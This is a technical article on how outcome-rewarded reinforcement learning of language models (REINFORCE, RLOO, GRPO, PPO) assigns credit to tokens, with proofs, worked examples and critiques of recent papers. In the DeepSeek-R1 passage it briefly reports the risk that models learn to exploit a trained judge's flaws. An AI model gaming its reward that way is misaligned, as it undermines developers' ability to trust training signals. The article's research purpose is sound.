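# Uniform per-token credit in outcome-rewarded language model training, and finer alternatives

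## How one final score becomes credit for every token

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after the initial training on text, chiefly to improve them at mathematics, programming and using software tools. Usually, the model samples several responses to a prompt, a program grades each final answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the better responses more likely. The grade is an *outcome reward*, a single score for the finished response, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. But a response consists of many tokens (words or pieces of words), and the update needs a number for each of them. Most current methods use *uniform credit*, which gives every token of a response the same number.

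Feng, in *Training LLMs using RL*, compares the procedure to teaching a fifth-grader mathematics by marking only her final answer, then making everything she wrote more or less likely next time. *Credit assignment* is the problem of telling which decisions led to a delayed reward, and it gets harder as responses get longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts responses at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. A task in which a model makes dozens of tool calls can run to several hundred thousand tokens before it is graded.

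### Prefixes, values and advantages

Reinforcement learning describes behaviour as a sequence of states and actions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this description to text generation. The state is the *prefix*, meaning the prompt and the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token fully determines the next state, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of token. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the prefix before token $t$ is $s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, and the model, with parameters $\theta$, picks $y_t$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) defines an outcome reward as one that gives zero to every token before the last and the whole reward $R$ to the last.

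The *value* of a prefix is the expected reward if the current model finishes the response from there:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t].$$

When the reward is 1 or 0, this is simply the model's chance of reaching a correct answer from that point. The *advantage* of a token is how much it raises or lowers that chance. The general definition compares the expected reward after a particular action with the expected reward before it. For text, where no reward arrives on the way and appending a token is deterministic, the definition reduces to a difference between two neighbouring values:

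$$A(s_t, y_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

with $R$ itself standing in for the value once the response is complete. If the model had a 50% chance of success and the next token lifts it to 70%, the token's advantage is +0.2. A token that changes nothing has an advantage of zero. Ideally, one would credit tokens by their advantages, but nobody can read these off a finished response. They have to come from extra sampling or from a prediction.

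### The policy gradient and the baseline

Training aims to raise the average reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$. Gradient methods need to know how $J$ changes with the parameters, and the checking program offers no help, because one cannot differentiate a verdict of "correct" with respect to the model's weights. The parameters do, however, determine how probable each response is. The *policy gradient* exploits this through the identity $\nabla_\theta p = p\,\nabla_\theta \log p$, which turns the derivative of an average into an average that one can estimate by sampling. Since the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the result is

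$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \right].$$

Estimating the right-hand side from sampled responses gives REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. For each token, the algorithm computes the direction in parameter space that would make that token more probable after its prefix. It then multiplies all these directions by $R$, adds them up and takes a small step along the sum. Because the same $R$ multiplies every token's direction, credit is uniform without any added assumption.

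A first remedy for this coarseness in classical reinforcement learning is to exclude from each action's credit any reward that arrived before the action, since the action cannot have caused it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this leaves the average update unchanged. With outcome rewards, it also leaves each token's credit unchanged, because no reward arrives before the last token.

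With rewards of 1 and 0, REINFORCE without a baseline raises the probability of successful responses but makes no update on failed ones. Practitioners therefore replace the reward $R$ with $R - b$, where $b$ is a *baseline*. As long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled response, the average update stays the same, and a well-chosen $b$ makes individual updates vary much less. The simplest choice is the running average of all training rewards. This average ignores prompt difficulty, so nearly all responses score above it on easy prompts and below it on hard ones.

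A more ambitious baseline predicts the value of each prefix separately. That is the job of a *critic*, a second network that learns alongside the model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used in 2022 to train InstructGPT on human preferences, relies on one. With a critic $V_\phi$, the credit can differ from token to token. One option is $R - V_\phi(s_t)$, the final reward minus the prediction at that point. Another is the change in the prediction across a single token, $\delta_t = V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$, which would match the advantage exactly if the critic were perfect. PPO usually blends the two by summing later changes with shrinking weights,

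$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots,$$

where $\lambda = 1$ recovers the first option and $\lambda = 0$ the second. A lower $\lambda$ brings less noise and more exposure to the critic's mistakes.

### From the critic to the group

The critic takes up a lot of memory. PPO typically keeps four models loaded: the one being trained, a frozen reference copy used to limit drift, a reward model and the critic. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, point out that the critic is usually about as large as the model being trained. They add that training the critic to be accurate at every token may be hard when only the last token receives a reward.

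In February 2024 two papers proposed doing without it. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that since the reward belongs to the whole response and appending tokens is deterministic, one may as well treat the entire response as a single action. They revived REINFORCE with a *leave-one-out* baseline (RLOO), which Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019. The model samples a *group* of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others:

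$$c_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

Shao and colleagues introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the average of the full group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$c_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Each token of response $i$ then receives $c_i$. The GRPO literature calls $c_i$ the token's "advantage", but it differs from the advantage defined above, which varies from token to token.

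Take a group of four responses, two correct and two wrong. The average reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus group average | RLOO | GRPO, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | +0.5 | +0.67 | +1 |
| Second | 1 | +0.5 | +0.67 | +1 |
| Third | 0 | −0.5 | −0.67 | −1 |
| Fourth | 0 | −0.5 | −0.67 | −1 |

Before any scaling, each token of a correct response receives +0.5 and each token of a wrong one −0.5, regardless of the response's length. The leave-one-out figures are always the group-average figures times $G/(G-1)$, here 4/3, so the two baselines differ only in step size. If only one response had been correct, its tokens would have received +0.75 and all the others −0.25, so a correct response gets more credit when correct responses are rare. If all four responses get the same score, every token receives zero credit. *What Broke &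 Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls this case the method's one blind spot.

Tokens that receive equal credit can still change the model by different amounts. A token that the model already produced with near certainty adds little to the gradient, because its probability can hardly rise. Implementations also differ in how they weight tokens by response length. The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over the group, so a token in a long response changes the model less than a token in a short one with the same reward. Neither effect depends on identifying which tokens were useful.

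Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether the critic could be dropped in summarisation and helpful-and-harmless dialogue. GPT-4 judged which of two responses was better. RLOO with four samples per prompt beat PPO in all three pairings of model and dataset, with win rates of 77.9% against 67.6%, 43.7% against 29.2%, and 64.1% against 32.0%. The last gap probably overstates RLOO's advantage, because the PPO model's responses in that pairing averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO, which looks more like a failed run than evidence about credit. A cleaner comparison set REINFORCE with a running-average baseline against a version with a learned baseline for every prefix. The win rates were 70.7% against 70.4%, 37.9% against 36.4%, and 55.3% against 52.3%, so the learned baseline did not help. Within PPO, rewards also fell steadily as the researchers lowered $\lambda$, which made training rely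 more on the critic's predictions. They attribute this to starting from a pretrained model, which concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens and so keeps the noise manageable. These experiments used short responses and a learned preference score, so the results may not carry over to reasoning that runs for thousands of tokens.

*DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with 64 samples per question to raise a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. It also tested a finer variant in which a trained judge scored each reasoning step. This variant did better than uniform credit in a comparison on a smaller model, but the simpler uniform version became more widely used.

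*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, spread this approach by applying GRPO from the earlier paper at scale. For each question, the model produced 16 responses of up to 32,768 tokens, later 65,536. DeepSeek used simple rules to check the answer and the format. It chose not to use trained judges for reasoning tasks, citing their cost and the risk that models would learn to exploit a judge's flaws. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. For most practical purposes, this result established that one number per response could train long reasoning.

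### How common uniform credit is now

A mid-2026 survey by Yang and colleagues finds that critic-free methods dominate current practice and that nearly all methods take credit from the complete, observed reward rather than from intermediate predictions. Some researchers still argue that critics help on long tasks. A survey of papers is an imperfect guide to what developers run, but the recipes of released models show the same pattern. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which documents a model from the chip company Nvidia, gives the GRPO formula with the same credit "for all $t$". Its version removes the penalty for drifting from a reference model and makes only one update per batch of samples, which leaves plain REINFORCE with group-normalised rewards. In October, Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reported GRPO training on tasks with many rounds of tool use, again with 16 samples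 per prompt. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), from November, still treats GRPO as the standard for finer methods to beat. Developers who do not publish their recipes may do something else.

Dissatisfaction with uniform credit is also common. Zhang counts 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, whose main contribution is a new way to assign credit in language model training. Of these, 21 address reasoning within one response, and 31 at least partly address tasks with tools or other environments. Zhang considers uniform credit a crude approximation that works for shorter responses.

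### One response, annotated

*DeepSeek-R1* reproduces part of a response in which the model squares both sides of an equation, continues, then writes "Wait, wait" and restarts the derivation. Such responses became more common as training went on. A shorter example, with an invented response and invented values, shows how uniform credit treats them. The prompt asks for the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 99. The model starts with a 50% chance of success. The response reaches the correct answer, and the average reward in its group is 0.5.

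| Passage | Role | Value after the passage | Change in value | Credit per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay, let me think about this carefully." | Filler | 0.50 | 0 | +0.5 |
| "Pair the ends: 1 + 99 = 100, 3 + 97 = 100, and so on." | Decisive step | 0.90 | +0.40 | +0.5 |
| "There are 50 pairs, which gives 5,000." | Error | 0.30 | −0.60 | +0.5 |
| "Wait, there are 50 numbers, so only 25 pairs." | Correction | 0.95 | +0.65 | +0.5 |
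| "The answer is 2,500." | Final answer | 1.00 | +0.05 | +0.5 |

The changes in value add up to +0.5, the reward minus the chance of success at the start. Uniform credit assigns this total to every token, including those that lowered the chance of success. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that, with a reward only at the end and no discounting, the credit depends on the response and not on the position within it. This update therefore makes the model slightly more likely both to open with the filler phrase and to miscount the pairs. Other samples offset this effect. Seven in ten continuations from the prefix that ends in the miscount fail, and in a group with the same average reward, every token in those responses, including the miscount, receives −0.5. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves that, with large enough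 groups, such opposing updates recover the token-level credit on average, up to a scale factor for each prompt.

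## Why uniform credit is right on average, and how much noise it adds

That recovery of token-level credit from opposing updates is one case of a general argument that holds for responses of any length, any network and groups as small as two. The argument covers only the average update. A single update can be far from that average, and the same algebra shows how much updates vary around it.

### The proof

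Write $g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ for the direction in parameter space that makes token $t$ more probable after its prefix. Over the model's own choices at that prefix, these directions average to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_t \mid s_t] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

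The reason is that the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so raising some of them must lower others.

Now take the reward that follows a particular token. By the definitions of value and advantage, its expectation is $V(s_{t+1}) = V(s_t) + A(s_t, y_t)$. Subtracting a baseline $b$ that does not depend on this response gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R - b \mid s_t, y_t] = A(s_t, y_t) + \big(V(s_t) - b\big).$$

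So the final reward minus the baseline is an unbiased sample of the token's advantage, shifted by $V(s_t) - b$. The shift depends on what the model wrote earlier, but it is the same for every token that the model could choose at this point. Multiplying by $g_t$ and averaging therefore removes it:

$$\mathbb{E}[(R - b)\,g_t] = \mathbb{E}[A(s_t, y_t)\,g_t] + \mathbb{E}\big[(V(s_t) - b)\;\mathbb{E}[g_t \mid s_t]\big] = \mathbb{E}[A(s_t, y_t)\,g_t].$$

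Summed over tokens, this is the update that exact advantages would give on average.

*SeeUPO* (2026) applies the same step to the group average in the limit of large groups, where the average equals the value of the prompt, $V(s_1)$. Crediting a token with $R - V(s_1)$ instead of $R - V(s_t)$ changes its update by a multiple of $V(s_t) - V(s_1)$. This difference depends only on earlier tokens, so the change in the update averages to zero. The leave-one-out baseline gives the same result without the large-group limit, because the rewards of the other responses are independent of this one.

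A baseline may also use information from outside the prefix. *Le Critique* (2026) gives a sufficient condition, which is that the extra information is independent of the current token given the prefix. The rest of the response generally does not meet this condition, which matters for averaging by length, discussed below.

### A two-token example

Suppose the first token is A or B, each with probability 0.5. The model succeeds 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. The second token is "So" or "Thus", each with probability 0.5, and has no effect on success. The prompt-level baseline is 0.5.

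After A, a response earns credit of +0.5 if it turns out correct and −0.5 if it does not, which averages to +0.4. Both fillers receive this average. Let a single number, the filler's *logit* $z$, set the probability of "So" to $1/(1+e^{-z})$, starting at $z = 0$. Sampling "So" moves $z$ by half the credit and sampling "Thus" moves it by minus half the credit, before multiplication by the learning rate. The two happen equally often and earn the same average credit, so the expected update is

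$$0.5 \times (0.5 \times 0.4) + 0.5 \times (-0.5 \times 0.4) = 0.$$

Individual updates are not zero. Their mean square is a quarter of the mean square credit, and it depends heavily on what one subtracts.

| Credit for the filler after A | If correct (90%) | If wrong (10%) | Average credit | Mean square update of the filler logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus the prompt average, 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.4 | 0.0625 |
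| Reward minus the value of the prefix, 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Exact advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the first two rows, 0.04, is noise from earlier tokens, because the filler receives credit for the earlier choice of A. A critic that predicted prefix values perfectly would remove this part. The remaining 0.0225 comes from later tokens, because one response in ten goes wrong after A regardless of the filler. Removing it requires knowing the value of the prefix both before and after the filler token.

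The first token's expected update under uniform credit is 0.2, exactly the derivative of the success rate with respect to the token's logit. The mean square is again 0.0625, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.0625 - 0.04} = 0.15$. The filler token's update is noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.25, even though the first token decides the outcome and the filler has no effect on it.

The split into past and future generalises. Since the changes in value along a response add up to $R - V(s_1)$, each token receives its own advantage plus everybody else's. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls the second part "aliased credit". Each advantage averages to zero given everything before it, so the advantages of different tokens are uncorrelated and their mean squares add:

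$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[A(s_t, y_t)^2] = \text{Var}(R) = p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the success rate on the prompt. For rewards of 0 and 1 this total never exceeds 0.25, however long the response. A longer response does not put more noise into the credit of each token. It spreads the same noisy credit over more tokens.

Only one of the two tokens in the example matters, and its expected update is the full 0.2. Adding a thousand fillers would not change that, because tokens do not divide the credit among themselves. This contradicts a common complaint about uniform credit. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *OPPO* that if only $k$ of $T$ tokens determine the outcome, uniform credit attenuates the signal at those tokens by a factor of $k/T$, which would halve the update in the example. *OPPO* is right that the other tokens receive updates with "zero expected contribution", and the drawback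 of uniform credit is the noise those updates add.

### How noise grows with length

In one sampled response, uniform credit multiplies the sum of all the token directions, $g_1 + \dots + g_T$, by one number. These directions are uncorrelated, so the mean squared length of the sum grows in proportion to the number of tokens, as in a random walk. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, show that a token's contribution depends on how open the choice was. Measured at the network's output, the squared length of $g_t$ is

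$$1 - 2\,\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) + \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)^2,$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. This is close to 0 for a near-certain token and 0.5 for an even choice between two. If the share of open choices stays the same, going from 500 tokens to 30,000 multiplies the typical length of the noise by $\sqrt{60}$, or about 7.7.

If we extend the example to one decisive token followed by 100 fillers, each with its own logit, the expected update has squared length 0.04, all of it from the decisive token. The noise from one response has mean squared length $100 \times 0.0625 + 0.0225 \approx 6.27$. Averaging about 157 responses would reduce the noise to the length of the expected update. Using the value of each prefix as the baseline would lower that number to 57, and with exact advantages a single response would give the correct update.

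A better baseline can remove some of this noise without judging which steps were useful. The average reward is the obvious choice but often not the best one. Suppose a model makes a single choice and gets it right 90% of the time. With the average reward, 0.9, as the baseline, the update to its logit is 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. With a baseline of 0.1, the update is 0.09 in both cases. Both baselines give an average update of 0.09, but the second gives no noise. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the classical formula for the best baseline for a prompt. It is the average reward weighted by the squared length of each response's gradient. The plain average is optimal only if reward and squared gradient length are uncorrelated. They doubt that this holds for language models, since longer responses have larger gradients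 and length correlates with reward. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states that, for large groups, GRPO is at least as accurate as a method with any other baseline that depends only on the prompt. The one-choice example shows that this claim also requires reward and squared gradient length to be uncorrelated.

Li, Xu and colleagues extend the weighting to each position, using the squared gradients that a response has accumulated so far. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the methods they compared against improved for hundreds of steps and then collapsed as the gradient suddenly grew, while theirs stayed stable. They report that their baseline with 4 responses per prompt matched the usual results with 32 and cut the number of generated tokens by more than 65%. If this result holds elsewhere, a good part of the extra sampling that uniform credit requires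 is due to the choice of baseline.

### Neutral choices drift

An update that averages zero can still move the model a long way if it happens often enough. In the two-token example, one sampled response moves the filler logit by the learning rate $\eta$ times a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25. Successive moves are uncorrelated, so their variances add. After $N$ updates the expected logit is still 0, but its standard deviation is about

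$$0.25\,\eta\,\sqrt{N}.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, this comes to 0.25 after 100 updates, 0.5 after 400 and 1.0 after 1,600. At one standard deviation from the start, the more common filler has a probability of 0.56, 0.62 and 0.73 respectively. Averaging each update over $G$ responses divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{G}$. The square-root law holds only while both fillers remain common, because the mean square update is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which shrinks as $p$, now the probability of "So", approaches 0 or 1.

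A trained model can therefore end up with a noticeable preference that never increased its reward. Such a preference should differ between training runs, because chance alone determines its direction. A preference that appears in the same direction in every run needs another explanation.

Population geneticists call the same effect *genetic drift*, in which a gene variant that makes no difference to survival spreads or dies out by chance. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares GRPO to this process, treating the finite group of responses as the finite population. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the idea to whole solutions. In its idealised model, GRPO preserves the relative probabilities of different correct solutions on average, but sampling noise can still shift them, and nothing restores a solution that becomes rare by chance.

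Genetic drift ends with one variant lost for good, but the probability of a choice controlled by a logit never quite reaches 0, so the comparison is less exact here. Zero-mean noise in the logit can even make a lopsided choice more balanced. For two options, a second-order expansion shows that noise raises the expected entropy (the unpredictability of the choice) when the more common option has a probability above about 0.82, and lowers it otherwise. Simulations in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) are consistent with this result. With rewards unrelated to the response and no clipping, entropy grew only when the starting choice was sufficiently skewed.

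Drift and a second, systematic effect both narrow a model's behaviour, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose one position offers two correct options with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong one with probability 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so each correct option has an advantage of +0.2. A logit's expected update is the option's probability times its advantage. This is +0.10 for the more common correct option and +0.06 for the other, so the gap between their logits widens although both options are equally good. This happens even with exact advantages, so finer credit would not prevent it.

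Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, observed the combined result in a small simulated task with three correct answers. Even from a uniform start, training settled on an arbitrary one of the three. Sampling noise broke the tie, and the push then widened the gap. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) derives the noise-free outcome, in which a correct solution that starts ahead eventually takes all the probability. Neither paper measures the drift of fillers. Where every available token leads to the same chance of success, all advantages are zero, so the push vanishes and only the slower random walk remains.

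### Shared parameters

With a separate logit for each choice, as assumed so far, noise on the filler tokens would not affect the decisive token. But a language model computes every token's probability from the same weights, so credit for one token also changes the probabilities of others.

The proof still holds when tokens share parameters, because it never assumes that the parameters are separate. The expected update is still the gradient of the success rate, but a neutral token's probability can now change on average. After a small step of size $\eta$ along $\nabla_\theta J$, the log-probability of a filler token changes by about $\eta\, g^\top \nabla_\theta J$, where $g$ is the gradient of that log-probability. This change is zero if the filler has its own parameters and usually nonzero if it shares them. A filler can therefore become more common in every run because it shares weights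 with something useful, even when the advantages are exact.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, measured how strong these interactions are. They compared each token's log-probability before and after single GRPO updates. Nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their own credit: many tokens in correct responses became less likely, and many in wrong responses more likely. To a first approximation, the change for token $j$ is

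$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big( c_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} c_k\, g_j^\top g_k \Big),$$

where $c_k$ is the credit of token $k$ and $N$ here counts the tokens in the batch. The first term is the token's own credit at work, and the sum is the influence of all the others. By their analysis, that influence is substantial mainly between two occurrences of the same token, both of which the model had predicted with low confidence.

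They tested this by leaving selected tokens out of the update and checking whether a given token became less likely as a result. Removing random tokens made it less likely about 50% of the time, as expected by chance. Removing uncertain occurrences of the same token made it less likely about 75% of the time.

The averaging in the proof can be seen within a single update. Because credits in a group sum to zero, the updates to a token such as "So" cancel if it appears equally often in correct and wrong responses and the contexts are similar enough. This leaves the covariance between a token's presence and the reward. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that tokens whose probability rose had higher values, estimated from sampled continuations, than tokens whose probability fell, in both correct and wrong responses. An update from correct responses alone mostly affected formatting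 and template tokens. Keeping all responses to a prompt in the same update and balancing correct against wrong ones improved training at several model sizes.

Their claim that cancellation also reduces variance is less secure, because it assumes that the gradients of two responses to the same prompt overlap positively. It follows from the first step of the proof that the average overlap is zero for independent samples from the current model.

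### Where training objectives depart from the proof

The commonly used GRPO objective contains several terms that the proof does not cover. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) gives the full objective, which includes token-by-token clipping as well as the scaling and the length averaging. Only some of these terms are harmless to a neutral token.

A baseline equal to the group's average reward includes the response's own reward with weight $1/G$. In expectation, this cancels $1/G$ of the gradient, so the expected update is $(G-1)/G$ times the correct one, as *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) proves. The group average and the leave-one-out baseline differ in step size by this factor. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) derives the factor separately for each turn of a multi-turn task. If fewer responses reach the later turns, those turns lose a larger fraction of the gradient.

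Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards cannot favour one token over another within a response, since all its tokens still receive one number, but it does change the weight of each prompt. In large groups, the divisor is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which multiplies the update by 2 for a prompt with a 50% success rate and by 10 for one with 99%. *Luck Is Not Skill* notes that its proof does not extend to this case, since the divisor depends on the response's own reward. For rewards of 0 and 1, however, the average update for each prompt still points in the right direction, even in small groups. The summed token directions average $\nabla_\theta p / p$ over correct responses and $-\nabla_\theta p / (1-p)$ over wrong ones. Both are multiples of the gradient of the success rate, so any rule that raises all correct responses in a group equally and lowers all wrong ones equally changes only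 the step size.

Dividing a response's credit by its length $T$ changes what training optimises, because $T$ depends on tokens the model has yet to write. For any score $f$ of a finished response, the average of $f$ times the summed token directions is the gradient of the expected score. With the baseline held fixed, dividing by length therefore follows the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)/T]$. If $b$ is 0.5, a wrong response scores −0.005 at 100 tokens and −0.0005 at 1,000 tokens. Filler that leaves accuracy unchanged therefore raises the expected score when the response is likely to fail and lowers it when the response is likely to succeed. This effect is systematic, so more samples will not remove it.

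Clipping limits how far the model moves when developers take several optimisation steps on one batch of responses. The objective stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by more than a set fraction since sampling, and stops penalising it once the probability has fallen by more than a set fraction. Whether this happens depends on the token, so the cancellation fails. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) isolate the effect in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* by making rewards random. The expected first-order change in entropy is then zero without clipping. With clipping, the limit on penalised tokens raises entropy and the limit on rewarded tokens lowers it. They derive these signs for simplified updates and for models that concentrate their probability on a few tokens, as pretrained language models do. Clipping can therefore systematically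 shift choices that don't affect the reward. Making one update per batch, as in the Nemotron-Cascade 2 recipe, largely avoids the problem.

**Stale samples.** The model that generated the responses is rarely identical to the one being trained, because the weights may have been updated since, and the software for generating text can compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. Weighting each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models restores the correct average update. But that ratio is a product over all tokens, and on long responses it can span several orders of magnitude. Weighting each token by its own ratio is far more stable. According to Han and Hu, this corrects for the choice of token at each prefix but not for how often each prefix occurs, so on average the updates optimize an approximation of the true objective. If the token ratios are also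 clipped or truncated, the usual group-average baseline leaves a further bias. Han and Hu remove it by subtracting the average weighted direction at each prefix, which is computed as a sum over the vocabulary.

### A reported failure, checked against the proof

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, by Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, proves that a baseline depending on the prefix introduces no bias, so uniform credit gives the same expected update as exact advantages would. The paper also calls uniform credit a "fundamental credit assignment failure". That is fair within one response, where a token's credit carries no information about whether that token helped, but it goes too far as a description of the training signal.

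Its main experiment concerns the *rank* of the gradient, roughly the number of independent directions it contains. Mishra and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with groups of 2, 4 and 8 responses and three random seeds for each. Every 50 steps they stacked the gradient contributions of the responses into a matrix, one row per response, and computed its singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each direction. The *effective rank*,

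$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2},$$

is 1 if a single direction dominates and equals the number of directions if all are equally strong. It stayed near 2 for all three group sizes. The authors conclude that each step moves the parameters along only about two directions and blame the combination of uniform credit with credits that sum to zero.

The measurement does not support that explanation. For a group of two, the effective rank cannot exceed 2, so only the larger groups are informative. Credits that sum to zero do not lower the rank, because multiplying independent rows by non-zero numbers leaves them independent. The update also adds the rows together, so one prompt moves the parameters along a single direction whatever the rank. Token-level credit would also produce one row per response, and the study includes no such run for comparison. A simpler possible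 explanation, which the authors also mention, is that responses to the same prompt resemble each other. Larger groups still learned faster in their experiment.

The paper also claims that GRPO becomes biased in tasks with several turns and a reward $r_h$ after each. At turn $h$, the credit exceeds the true advantage on average by

$$r_1 + \dots + r_{h-1} + V(s_h) - V(s_1),$$

where $s_h$ is now the prefix at the start of turn $h$. The formula correctly describes the error in the credit as an estimate of the advantage. It does not describe an error in the expected gradient. Everything in it is settled before the model acts at turn $h$, so it belongs to the part that averages to zero. The result of Shen and colleagues covers the past rewards, and the argument in *SeeUPO* covers the difference in values. That difference also arises at every token after the first in a single-turn response, a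 case in which Mishra and colleagues call GRPO exact. Past rewards do add noise, and more of it as turns accumulate, which is a good reason to leave them out of the credit.

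## What theory says about grading steps instead of answers

Exact advantages would remove the noise in uniform credit, but they can't be determined from a finished response alone. Developers can pay people to grade every step or train a model to do it, but both are expensive. Whether the expense is justified depends partly on whether step grades contain information that a large enough number of final scores lacks. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that in one setting they contain little such information.

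### Turning total rewards into step rewards

The setting is *offline*: the learner has a fixed set of recorded trajectories (sequences of $H$ states and actions) and cannot collect more. Each step has a true reward that depends only on the current state and action, but the learner sees only the total reward $R$ for each trajectory.

The conversion is a regression. From a class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, the learner picks the one whose step rewards best add up to the recorded totals:

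$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R \Big)^2.$$

It fits $\hat r$ on half of the data, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and passes the result to any offline algorithm that expects step rewards. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward and totals lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error in a policy's estimated average reward is at most a constant times

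$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $n$ is the number of trajectories and $C(\pi)$ measures *coverage*. To compute $C(\pi)$, take each state and action at each step, and divide how often $\pi$ gets there by how often the policy that produced the data did. $C(\pi)$ is the largest of these ratios. If it is 5, nothing that $\pi$ does at any single step is more than five times rarer in the data.

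This is a much weaker requirement than covering whole trajectories. Suppose a task has 20 steps, with one state and two possible actions at each step, and the data come from choosing actions at random. Any fixed sequence of actions has a coverage ratio of 2, because each of its actions appears in half of the data, but the complete sequence appears in only about one in a million trajectories.

Matching the totals is enough, even though errors at individual steps can cancel out. For example, the fitted reward could be 0.3 too high at one step and 0.3 too low at a later one. If a new policy combined the first step with a different later step, the errors might no longer cancel. The proof rules this out for states that the data visit often. Given the state, what happened before it is independent of what happens after it. If the error accumulated before that state varied much, later errors could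 not cancel it, and the totals would fit badly. The accumulated error must therefore be nearly constant at every well-visited state. Errors may remain large at rarely visited states, but coverage limits how often the new policy reaches them.

### What "no harder" leaves out

Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, "up to polynomial factors in horizon". Those factors can be large. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) analyzes the case where step rewards lie between 0 and 1. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy over $H$ steps, a learner that sees only total rewards needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. The known lower bound with step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 steps, the extra factor of $H$ means about 100 times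 as many trajectories, ignoring constants. No algorithm can avoid this extra factor in the worst case, even on a simple chain with two actions per step. That worst case depends on the totals being noisy. With exact totals, 101 well-chosen trajectories would reveal every difference between actions on a 100-step chain of this kind.

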